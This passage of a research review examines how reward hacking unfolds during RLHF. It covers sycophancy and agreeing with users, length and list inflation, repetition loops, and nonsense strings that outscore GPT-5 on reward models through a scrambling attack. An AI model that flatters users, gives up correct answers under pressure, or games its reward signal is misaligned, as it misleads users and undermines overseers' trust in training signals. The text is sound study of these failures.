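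These forms may begin at different times. Kinder comments on a poem require only a change of tone, whereas giving way to the user often means replacing a right answer with a wrong one. A judge can't always tell kinds of sycophancy apart by reading the output. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations with social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal representations from layer 14 onward. Someone tracking a single sycophancy score could therefore miss that two modes rise at different times.

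Researchers also have no agreed way to detect sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring it in the literature and notes that researchers do not check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether sycophancy comes from RLHF. The base policy in an RLHF run has already been pretrained to predict text and then fine-tuned on demonstrations, so sycophancy could first appear at either of those earlier stages.

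In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether models agree with users who introduce themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), they found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinion and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A 2023 rerun of one of these tests on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy in the pretrained models and clear agreement only in later instruction-tuned ones. Another 2023 study found sycophancy in Google's pretrained PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, and more of it after instruction tuning.

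Yao and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from mixing up two behaviors. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, from the pretrained model to the released one in each family. Each model answered a multiple-choice question twice, once with no suggestion and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the model's *lead*, the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and the *push*, the amount by which the suggestion reduced that lead.

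Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared the strength of ten pairs of suggestions across the model families and four datasets. The released model ranked the pair the same way as its pretrained version in 196 of 200 cases. However, some of a suggestion's effect has little to do with agreement, because a sentence that mentioned option B without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim.

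Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, made the models much surer of their answers. The lead of their preferred answer grew by a factor of about two to twenty, so suggestions changed fewer answers even though the push was no weaker. Suppose a pretrained model's answer has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes against it by 2, so the answer changes. If post-training raises the lead to 4 and the push to 3, the answer stays the same. Counting changed answers would then show less sycophancy, although the suggestion moves the model 50% further.

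When a user objected in conversation without naming another answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This behavior already appeared after fine-tuning on demonstrations. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave way most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in the OLMo 2 family the rate rose at every stage.

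By the definition of a base rate, this form of sycophancy therefore belongs to the base policy, and preference training can increase or decrease it. The evidence covers only answer letters from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, measured after finished stages of training and not at steps within a stage. Yao and colleagues also cite studies that disagree with theirs. One found that pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon about half of their answers under a similar challenge, and another found that this tendency grows mainly during preference training.

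Measured sycophancy also depends heavily on when the user suggests an answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer before the question, post-trained models adopted it on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right, compared with 61% to 100% when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer.

### How much does agreement pay?

Human preference data gives some support to the claimed order. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favored truthful answers.

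No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer that matches the user's views should therefore win at most about 56% of comparisons that are otherwise equal. By the preference formula, that is a premium of 0.24. If 5% of the base policy's answers flatter the user in this way, the share would reach half only at η ≈ 12. Lists reached half at η = 3.4, using the 65.5% choice rate for structured answers.

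This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because only the agreement figure comes from an attempt to control for other features. A reward model can also turn a slight human preference into a strong one, as the WebGPT reward model did with length. A base rate of 5% is too low for some forms of sycophancy. If the fine-tuned model already gives in to users half the time, that form is at the halfway mark before the first RLHF update.

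Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. But the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 samples according to an earlier reward model, so the result probably reflects detail and polish as well as agreement.

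The reward model usually scored a correction higher than an agreeing answer when the correction explained why the user was wrong. For the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. So agreement can raise the reward on one prompt and lower it on another, and an average over prompts hides this.

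### What optimization raised and lowered

Wang and colleagues write that sycophancy increases significantly during RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found more mixed results, even for a single reward model.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tested best-of-n sampling, using the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. The KL formula gives about 2.5 nats for n = 32. Biased answers and mimicry both became less common as n increased. The paper also tested the reward model with a short dialogue added before its input, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n with this version consistently selected less sycophantic responses, so the ordinary reward model didn't favor truth as strongly as the same network could.

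"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measured sycophancy over the reinforcement learning run that produced Claude 2. Two forms of it, biased feedback and mimicry, increased during the run. Sycophancy was already present at the start, which the paper interprets as a sign that pretraining and fine-tuning contributed. The paper also argues that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out.

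Mimicry thus fell under best-of-n and rose under reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. The two experiments started from different policies and used different mixes of prompts. By the covariance rule, either difference can reverse the direction of the change in mimicry, because the premium depends on which other answers the policy gives.

Sharma and colleagues' results are the closest thing to an onset curve for sycophancy, but they don't show where sycophancy falls in the claimed order because the study didn't track length and lists on the same checkpoints. The best-of-n experiment also didn't test giving way to the user, the form of sycophancy that Yao and colleagues found post-training adds.

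A reward model can be slow to remove sycophancy from a policy that starts out very sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues prompted the helpful-only model to agree with the user's misconceptions and then applied best-of-n with n = 4,096, or about 7.3 nats. Sycophancy fell, but about 75% of the selected responses to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. With an ideal reward model that always prefers the truth, about 25% were, presumably because none of the 4,096 samples for those misconceptions was truthful. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the Claude 2 reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

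### Prompts where the reward favors agreement

By the amplification theorem, agreement grows on prompts where it is correlated with high reward. To measure how many prompts meet this condition, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hints at an answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

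On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer. The higher scores could partly reflect style, since an agreeing answer tends to sound more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues note that they did not control for length or tone.

They then split the prompts by which side the reward model favored and ran best-of-n on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Sycophancy rose with n where the reward model favored agreement and fell where it favored correction. Over the full set of prompts, a version of the model further trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model.

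That is a little surprising, because the reward models favored correction on most prompts. One explanation is that the PPO version came from a separate open-source project, which may have used a reward model with different biases. But the ideal policy can behave this way even with the same reward model. Assume that 20% of responses agree with the user on every prompt, and that the premium for agreement is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the other 65%. These numbers are invented, and the rates follow from the formula for the odds:

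| η | Agreement where the premium is +1 | Agreement where it is −1 | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 13% | 19% |
| 1.1 | 43% | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 4 | 93% | 0.5% | 33% |

On a third of the prompts, sycophancy rises from the first update and doubles by η ≈ 1. The average across all prompts dips, returns to its starting value at η ≈ 1.1 and then climbs towards 35%, so a researcher who plotted only the average would conclude that sycophancy appears late. If onset means doubling, the average never reaches it, because it can't exceed 35%.

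If the base rate were 50% instead of 20%, the average would fall towards the same 35%. So whether the average rises or falls can depend on how sycophantic the base policy is, which might partly explain why mimicry moved in opposite directions in Sharma and colleagues' two experiments.

The covariance rule also predicts that sycophancy will rise first and fastest on questions where the base policy is uncertain. If the base policy puts nearly all its probability on the right answer, it almost never produces a response that agrees with a mistaken user, so optimization has little to amplify. A test set of easy questions would therefore show a later onset than a test set of hard ones, even in the same run.

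The three reward models are small, and deployed systems often use larger ones. However, Fein and colleagues found sycophancy bias in the five newer reward models they tested.

### Does flattery come with length?

In the claimed order, padding appears first, then lists, then flattery, which suggests that a policy stops gaining from one exploit before it develops the next. But flattering answers may tend to be longer, since praise adds words. If so, a reward for length makes both lists and flattery more common from the start.

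Suppose the reward has a correlation of 0.72 with length, as the WebGPT reward model's did, and no preference for flattery itself. If 5% of the base policy's answers flatter the user and flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with length, then flattery's correlation with the reward is 0.3 × 0.72 ≈ 0.22. At a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, average length rises by 0.72 standard deviations, as before, or from 200 to about 229 tokens if the standard deviation is 40. Flattery rises by 0.22 of its own standard deviation, from 5% to about 9.7% of answers. Flattery has almost met the doubling criterion while length has grown by only about 14%, even though the reward favors flattery only because flattering answers tend to be longer.

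The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but researchers have started to measure how length and sycophancy are related in practice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did so for the responses of eight language models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The correlation need not be positive on every prompt, because a correction has to explain what the user got wrong and can therefore be longer than an agreement. Shapira and colleagues give two example answers to a user who thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The agreeing answer has 33 words and the correction has 44. On prompts like this, pressure towards longer answers would make agreement rarer.

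Padding and flattery could also be linked inside the reward model. A typical reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response. If padded and flattering answers had nearly the same representation, they would have to get nearly the same score. Both would then get extra reward from the first update, and their order would depend mostly on their base rates and on the onset criterion. Treating them as separate stages would make little sense.

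One way to look for such a link is to train a detector on these representations. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one, called the Auditor, against a policy that searches for exploits. The Auditor's training examples of exploits are responses that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from it in a direction unlike the one that separates good answers from bad ones. A researcher could train such a detector only on padded answers and see whether it also flags flattering answers of ordinary length. Long flattering answers would not test this, because the detector might be responding to their length.

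### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes the change to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training.

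On that account, the reward changed, which can suddenly increase flattery without further optimization. With the invented base rate of 5% and premium of 0.8 from earlier, about 21% of responses flatter the user at η = 2. If a change in the reward doubles the premium to 1.6, the share at the same η is about 56%. Users who compared the two releases would see a sudden jump in flattery, but they couldn't tell from it when flattery begins during a training run.

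Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as when users rate their own conversations. A user who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, whereas an independent rater may not share the misconception. If the signals that OpenAI overweighted came from such ratings, the conjecture would help explain the flattery, but it remains untested.

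Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in GPT-4 in 2023, before OpenAI released and withdrew a particularly flattering model in April 2025. Chatbots had been producing long, heavily formatted answers for years by the time of that rollback, but its date doesn't show that flattery appears later than those answers.

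## What does the output look like at the extreme?

The claimed order ends in repetition and incoherent text. The clearest published example of a policy pushed that far is from 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They used PPO to train summarization policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a range of KL coefficients. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts.

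Light optimization improved the summaries. With more of it, labelers liked them less while the reward model kept predicting that they would like them more. At the far end the two were anti-correlated, so a higher score meant a worse summary. The appendix gives figures for three policies that trained against this reward model:

| KL coefficient β | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|
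| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β multiplied the divergence by five, slightly more than the factor of four that the approximation K ≈ η² · Var(r)/2 gives. The printed samples come from a policy at 250 nats, but the paper doesn't give its β. A rough extrapolation from the table puts it at about 0.015, roughly a third of the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues chose for their final policies. This suggests that a fairly small change in one setting separated a good summarizer from a broken one.

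Best-of-n can't get near this point, so seeing the output there requires a trained policy. The paper's best-of-n experiments went up to n = 2,048, or about 6.6 nats, and reaching 250 nats would take about e²⁵¹ samples per prompt.

### The same complaint for every post

Stiennon and colleagues print eight of the overoptimized summaries next to human-written ones. In one, a man who wants to learn gymnastics "stubbornly postponees" it. In another, a landlord does the same with a fridge repair, and the summary ends with "pls halp". All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls", whether the post is about a roommate's rent, an ex or unemployment.

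Each summary still has its own subject and, as Stiennon and colleagues note, keeps the rough gist of the post. Some details look made up, though. Six of the eight mention a compromise that someone tried or offered, while none of the human-written summaries do.

This template matches few of the six behaviors. The summaries are long for the task and their language is broken, but they contain no lists or hedges, and their tone is closer to abuse than to flattery. The template repeats across prompts, so a detector that looks for repeated phrases within one response would miss it.

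The plea for help at the end may come from a known flaw. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project often scored a summary higher when someone added "What should I do?" to it, even when the post asked for no advice. Stiennon and colleagues don't draw this connection.

At a divergence of 250 nats, the base policy's probability of writing a typical one of these summaries is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹ or less. Training therefore can't have reached this text in one step and presumably got there piece by piece. "Pls" and swearing are common on Reddit, and the base policy probably produced both now and then. Once most summaries contained "pls", the policy could sample other oddities alongside it.

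The long waiting times calculated earlier for very rare exploits therefore apply to exploits that earn no reward until they are complete. If each small step earns a little reward, training can end at text that the base policy would never have generated.

### Longer summaries came before broken ones

Length was already a problem in this project at much lower optimization. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other labelers preferred it 76.4% of the time. (A table in the appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit added text, the two rates were nearly equal, at 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for the labelers.

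The final policies learned to write summaries near the top of the allowed range of 24 to 48 tokens. On news articles, which they had not trained on, the larger policy's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for the fine-tuned model of the same size.

To find out how much of the labelers' approval came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from the policies that wrote the two summaries and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that log ratio to zero estimates the result for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the policies' win rate against the human-written summaries dropped by about 5 points, and the larger policy still won about 65% of the time.

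Those final policies were 14 to 18 nats from the base policy, and labelers rated them highly for coherence. On this task, extra length was present at under 20 nats and broken language at 250, which is good evidence that incoherence comes after length. But it is weak evidence for a full sequence, because the final policies were trained against later reward models and there are no printed samples between 19 and 250 nats, so the template could have started anywhere in between. The 48-token limit also left little room for length to keep growing.

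### Four end states

Researchers use words like "collapse" and "gibberish" for at least four different outcomes.

| End state | What the policy writes | Where it is best documented |
|---|---|---|
| One template | The same phrases for every prompt | Reddit summaries at 250 nats |
| Loop | The same words or tokens until it runs out of room | Training on preference pairs, and models that have not yet had reinforcement learning |
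| High-scoring nonsense | Scraps of code and of several languages | A deliberate attack on reward models |
| Self-dialogue | A conversation with itself | One example from a chat model |

The evidence is thinnest for self-dialogue. In an appendix to their paper on length bias, Shen and colleagues show one example of a policy "collapsing and engaging in self-talking". They attribute this to overoptimization of a flawed reward model and speculate that the policy had lost its ability to follow instructions. They don't report how often this happened or at what training step.

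Self-dialogue could be an extreme form of length inflation. Shen and colleagues' training data marked conversation turns with "Human:" and "Assistant:", so a policy that failed to stop after its own turn could go on to write the user's next line. Their reward model tended to score longer text higher, which could have encouraged this.

Their summarization experiment also weighs against the idea that removing the KL penalty leads straight to nonsense. Summaries from the unpenalized policy were much longer, but they still had a 42% win rate with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 58% for the penalized policy. Mostly gibberish summaries would surely have done worse.

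When sampling responses for training in their chat runs, Shen and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that the response already contains. Loops would probably have been more common without it.

### Loops can start before reinforcement learning

A model can fall into repetition loops without being trained on a reward. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centered language models, describes "doom loops", in which a reasoning model repeats a span of text until it reaches its output limit. Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers collected the model's own loops, found the token at which each one started, and trained the model to choose other tokens there that it had already ranked as plausible.

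Such loops therefore come partly from the base policy. They also become more frequent when the model samples at a low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Suppose that after a few repeats a model has a 60% chance of repeating again and a 40% chance of moving on. Its chance of making 20 more repeats in a row is about 0.004%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the 60% to 69% and makes 20 more repeats about 17 times as likely.

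Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that a smaller β typically reduces the entropy of a policy's output, concentrating it on fewer choices, much as a lower temperature would. Loops could therefore become more common during training even if the reward model never scored repetition highly. Nobody seems to have separated this effect from that of a reward model that favors repetition.

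Loops also appear in preference optimization, the group of methods that includes DPO. In the main run of *ECHO* (2026), 96% of samples ended in a repetition loop. Other runs collapsed in ways that a count of repeated phrases misses. In some, the degenerate text appeared only after the visible answer ended, where a reader would never see it, which sounds a little like self-dialogue. In others, the text kept changing its surface form, or the probability moved to a group of rare, related words.

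Verma's book, written from a practitioner's view, lists "repetition collapse" as a failure in which loops start at about step 50 of a run. Verma attributes the loops to a reward that repetitive text can exploit and includes the KL penalty among the fixes. In a separate entry, "reference drift", the KL coefficient β is too low, so divergence climbs without limit and the reward keeps rising while quality on held-out tests falls, usually between steps 100 and 300. Verma advises keeping β at 0.001 or above.

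This is one author's experience with small budgets, and the rewards were program checks. It links weak penalties to drift and exploitable rewards to loops, so a weak penalty probably lets a policy drift far enough to use an exploit that the reward already contains. The β of 0.001 doesn't carry over to RLHF either, because β only has meaning relative to the size of the reward. A unit test usually gives a reward of 0 or 1, whereas a reward model's scores can span dozens of points.

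### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

In the invented table of base rates and premiums, a nonsense string got an extra score of 5, which could only come from a reward model misjudging unfamiliar text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that current reward models can misjudge such text by much more.

In one attack, a language model was trained with GRPO, but each response was scrambled before the reward model scored it. The scrambling replaced every token with another according to a fixed rule, which turned fluent sentences into nonsense. The score for the nonsense was the language model's reward, so over training the model learned to write responses that scrambled into high-scoring strings. In one version, the rule was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, token numbers from a model with a different vocabulary were decoded with the reward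 model's vocabulary.

They attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The table shows average scores on 100 prompts and, in brackets, the share of nonsense responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
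|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Nonsense from mismatched vocabularies | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Nonsense from a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning nonsense repeated names from computer code, such as "BrowserAnimationModule", among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63. On average, the shuffled nonsense scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. If the preference formula held for a gap that large, labelers would choose the nonsense about 260 billion times for every time they chose GPT-5's answer.

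With a premium of 26.3 instead of 5, a string with the invented base rate of 10⁻⁹ would take over at η* = 0.79, even before long answers do at 0.85. But no ordinary policy would write these strings that often. They run to 2,048 tokens, and if each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance under the base policy, the whole string would have a log-probability of about −14,000 nats and take over at η ≈ 540. Any repetition inside the strings would make them more likely, as it did for the silent teacher's empty messages.

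### Would ordinary RLHF find these strings?

Zhang, Huo and colleagues didn't test this, but several of their results suggest that a fluent policy would have difficulty reaching nonsense. Random nonsense scores far below a sensible answer, so a policy that started to drift toward it would lose reward, and training would push it back. The attack avoided this problem by starting from scrambled text. Before training, its responses had an average reward of −18.15 and only about 1% scored higher than GPT-5's, but training could raise the reward by moving from one nonsense string to a better-scoring one.

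Partial versions of a string also score poorly. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut responses short in the version with mismatched vocabularies, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on the Llama-based model, well below GPT-5's average. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the score above 30. The Reddit template was probably different, since a summary with only one of its quirks may already have scored a little higher.

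The attack also ran without a KL penalty. Even so, an earlier reinforcement learning attack by Bukharin and colleagues, in which the reward model scored the attacker's own unscrambled text, produced only readable responses. Similarly, when Li and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO training against a reward model from the same Skywork family, answers grew longer but also scored higher on Arena-Hard.

High-scoring nonsense exists, but a policy that starts from fluent text has no obvious way to reach it. It might get there if something else made it lose fluency first.

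### The end of a sequence, or a broken run?

When gibberish exploits the reward model, a weak KL penalty and a late stage of optimization are the same explanation for it, a larger η. The Reddit template fits this description well, since the reward model scored it highly and it appeared much farther from the base policy than the longer summaries did.

Gibberish can also come from unstable training rather than overoptimization. The method in *Robust Policy Optimization* subtracts a baseline, a reference value, from the reward of each response before updating the policy. In an experiment without the baseline, the policy's choice of tokens became random, entropy rose sharply, the responses turned into gibberish, and the reward collapsed. In overoptimization, the reward model's score keeps rising and entropy usually falls. Plotting both quantities for a run that ends in gibberish therefore helps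 identify the cause, because a falling score means that the policy was not exploiting the reward model.

In some runs, entropy may collapse and then explode, a pattern listed in the symptom guide at the front of Verma's book. Someone who looked only at the final checkpoint of such a run would see random text and could easily mistake it for the last stage of reward hacking.

Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't clearly separate the two explanations either. In *ARMOR* (2026), researchers took the best policy from a run that was starting to overoptimize, made it the new KL reference, and resumed training with different penalty coefficients. They conclude that the penalty isn't enough to keep training stable while still improving the policy, because it discourages the policy from writing text the reference would rarely write, but not from abandoning good answers the reference would give.

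A policy can abandon good answers with only a small increase in KL divergence. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over ten good answers, settling on one of them adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests which answer would remain, showing theoretically that without a KL penalty, a policy collapses onto the successful strategies that were most probable at the start.

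A policy can therefore begin to give everyone the same answer at a KL divergence of a few nats, long before its outputs look broken. The Reddit template combined this sameness with text that was extremely improbable under the base policy, but the two need not start together. A study that treats "repetition" as one behavior could place it early or late, depending on whether it counts similar answers to one prompt, shared phrases across prompts, or loops within a response.

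Repeating the run can help identify the cause of the gibberish. If it disappears with a lower learning rate, even when the policy reaches the same KL divergence, training was probably unstable. If a new random seed leads to the same odd phrases at about the same divergence, the reward model probably gives them high scores.

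## Does the order hold across tasks, reward models and laboratories?

The claimed order fails across tasks at its first step, since the same training method can make answers longer on one task and shorter on another. Changing only the reward model's random seed can also change whether lists come to dominate the answers. Results from different laboratories are the hardest to compare because each laboratory has published curves for a different behavior.

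### One method on three tasks

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used PPO to train policies at Google on dialogue, Reddit summaries and news summaries. The reward models for dialogue and Reddit learned from human preferences, while the reward for news came from a classifier that estimates whether the article supports the summary.

| Task | What changed during training |
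|---|---|
| Dialogue | Lists appeared in about 50% of answers, compared with about 8% in the preference data. |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. |
| News summaries | Summaries quickly became shorter, and numbers made up a smaller share of the text. |

The news result reverses the first step of the claimed order. A short summary makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 5% chance of lacking support, a summary with five claims is fully supported 77% of the time, and a summary with one claim 95% of the time. Numbers are easy to get wrong, which may be why the policy dropped them faster than other words.

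On Reddit posts, copying may not be a separate exploit. The copied passage and the summary both doubled in length, so the copied share of the summary may have stayed about the same.

The dialogue result shows that a slight preference can be enough for a behavior to spread. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the data show no obvious preference for them. The starting policy had learned from the preferred answers and probably used lists about 8% of the time. This run had β = 0.05, or η = 20. If training reached the ideal policy, the odds formula implies that going from 8% to 50% takes a premium of only 0.12. That corresponds to labelers choosing the list version 53% of the time, a preference few people would notice in the data.

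These runs can't show whether length or lists came first. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted lists only for dialogue and length only for summaries.

### Five reward models that make the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues hoped to prevent reward hacking by averaging several reward models. For each size of reward model, they pretrained five copies from scratch with different random seeds. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely varied between copies. Yet when two of the largest copies, with 3 billion parameters each, scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top score to different ones about 60% of the time.

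Averaging reward models cancels errors that only some of them make. With best-of-64 sampling on Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85% of the time, according to a larger reward model, and summaries chosen by averaging five reward models won 90% of the time.

Averaging the reward models did not remove the lists. About half of the answers ended up with lists in three of the five dialogue runs with a single reward model, and the same was true in the run with the average. The reward models all gave lists high scores, so averaging could not cancel the error. The explanation in *Helping or Herding?* is that such models disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

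The other two dialogue runs evidently ended with a different share of lists, although all five reward models were trained on the same comparisons. The reward model's random seed can therefore affect whether a stage of the claimed order appears, even within one laboratory and dataset.

The reward model also affects how soon quality starts to fall. The table gives the η at which dialogue quality peaked, as scored by the larger reward model.

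| Parameters in each reward model | One reward model | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 10 | 20 |
| 770 million | 20 | 40 or more |
| 3 billion | 40 | 100 or more |

"Or more" means that quality was still rising at the largest η tested. The η values are widely spaced, but at η = 20 the policy is clearly past its peak with the smallest reward model and still improving with the largest. A behavior that appears at η = 20 could therefore be an early symptom in one study and a late one in another.

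### Equal rewards, different starting times

To compare exploits fairly, a researcher would want each to earn the same extra reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second looks for a single planted feature and adds 0.5 to the reward when it finds that feature. Keeping the two scores separate shows when the policy starts collecting the bonus.

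Onset in this study is the first step at which the average bonus passes a threshold and enough of the high-scoring answers show the feature. By then, roughly a fifth of all answers show it. The researchers repeat the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and report the most common step. The full range is given here in brackets.

| Planted feature | Health questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
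| Polite or reassuring closing | 68 (68–79) | Never |
| Particular words, such as "feel free" | 91 (91–95) | 116 (115–161) |
| Fixed three-part format | Never | 301 (301–443) |
| Praise for its own answer | 460 (460–466) | 478 (478–492) |

Within each task the ranges don't overlap, so the order is the same for all 12 definitions of onset, unlike in the invented run with lengths and lists. Favored words came long before self-praise on both tasks. But the polite closing and the fixed format each took hold on only one task. The researchers suspect that these features are too rare on the other task for the policy to find them in time.

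Every feature earned the same bonus, so something else must explain the timing. The researchers measured how often each feature appeared in successful answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, whereas the favored words were about equally common in both. Under the covariance rule, a feature's premium is the bonus plus the difference in rubric score between answers with and without it, so a feature that tends to appear in bad answers has a premium smaller than the bonus.

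This explanation works better within a task than between tasks. Favored words in instruction following were more strongly associated with success than any other feature, but they started later than both the favored words and the polite closing did on health questions.

The size of the bonus can also change the order of behaviors that start close together. On health questions, favored words started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. If a judge valued the words twice as much as the closing, the two would start almost together, at steps 70 and 68. Self-praise started several hundred steps later, so its place in the order is much less likely to change. Chance could also affect a close order, because each onset appears to come from one run, and Deng and colleagues' 24% error for typical onsets is about the size of the gap between steps 68 and 91.

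This tests the method more than the behaviors in the claimed order. Formatting is the only one of the six that was planted, since the planted self-praise flatters the answer rather than the user. Each run also had only one planted feature, so planted exploits never competed with each other.

### Several behaviors in one run

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) come closest to identifying when several behaviors appear in the same run. They trained a version of Qwen3.5 with GRPO-style updates for 200 steps on two tasks. One was writing short stories, scored by a public reward model, and the other was replying to counseling patients, scored by a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences.

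Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent responses with their scores and looked for bad habits among the higher-scoring ones. When it found a new habit, a judge started subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every response that showed it. The table sorts these habits into the six behaviors, which takes some judgment, and gives the step at which Baldo and colleagues added the first penalty for each behavior.

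| Behavior | Stories | Counseling |
|---|---|---|
| Length inflation | 25 | 25 (unrequested explanations) |
| Hedging | Not flagged | 87 |
| Lists and formatting | 175 (fake logs and documents) | 187 (long lists of instructions) |
| Sycophancy | Not flagged | 5 (crediting patients with insights) |
| Repetition | 90 (a line from the prompt as a refrain) | Not flagged |
| Incoherence | 15 (garbled text) | Not flagged |

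Length inflation appeared early on both tasks but was not the first degenerate behavior on either. For stories, the flagged fragments appeared ten steps before length inflation and included stray Chinese characters and malformed words inside otherwise readable sentences.

In a further counseling run, the policy talked with a simulated patient over several turns. The first of 13 flagged habits to appear was making the patient's own plan longer and more complicated. Unearned praise came third, before hedging (sixth) and numbered lists (seventh), whereas the claimed order puts flattery after both.

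In another run with the same policy and task, Baldo and colleagues used a reward model retrained to penalize the habits they had found. The new list of habits was mostly different, and its second entry was replies that were too short, such as "Night." Changing the reward model was enough to produce the opposite of length inflation.

These steps show when the reading model detected each habit, not when the habit began. The model could add only one penalty per check, so a habit that was common from the beginning might have gone unpenalized for many steps. Its instructions also named length inflation as a typical pattern, which probably helped it detect that habit early. Each new penalty also changed the reward for the rest of training.

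The runs without penalties avoid this problem, but Baldo and colleagues plot only a few narrow patterns for them. The share of counseling replies that start with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries collapsed onto a template in the same way at 250 nats, but the text here is still recognizably a story.

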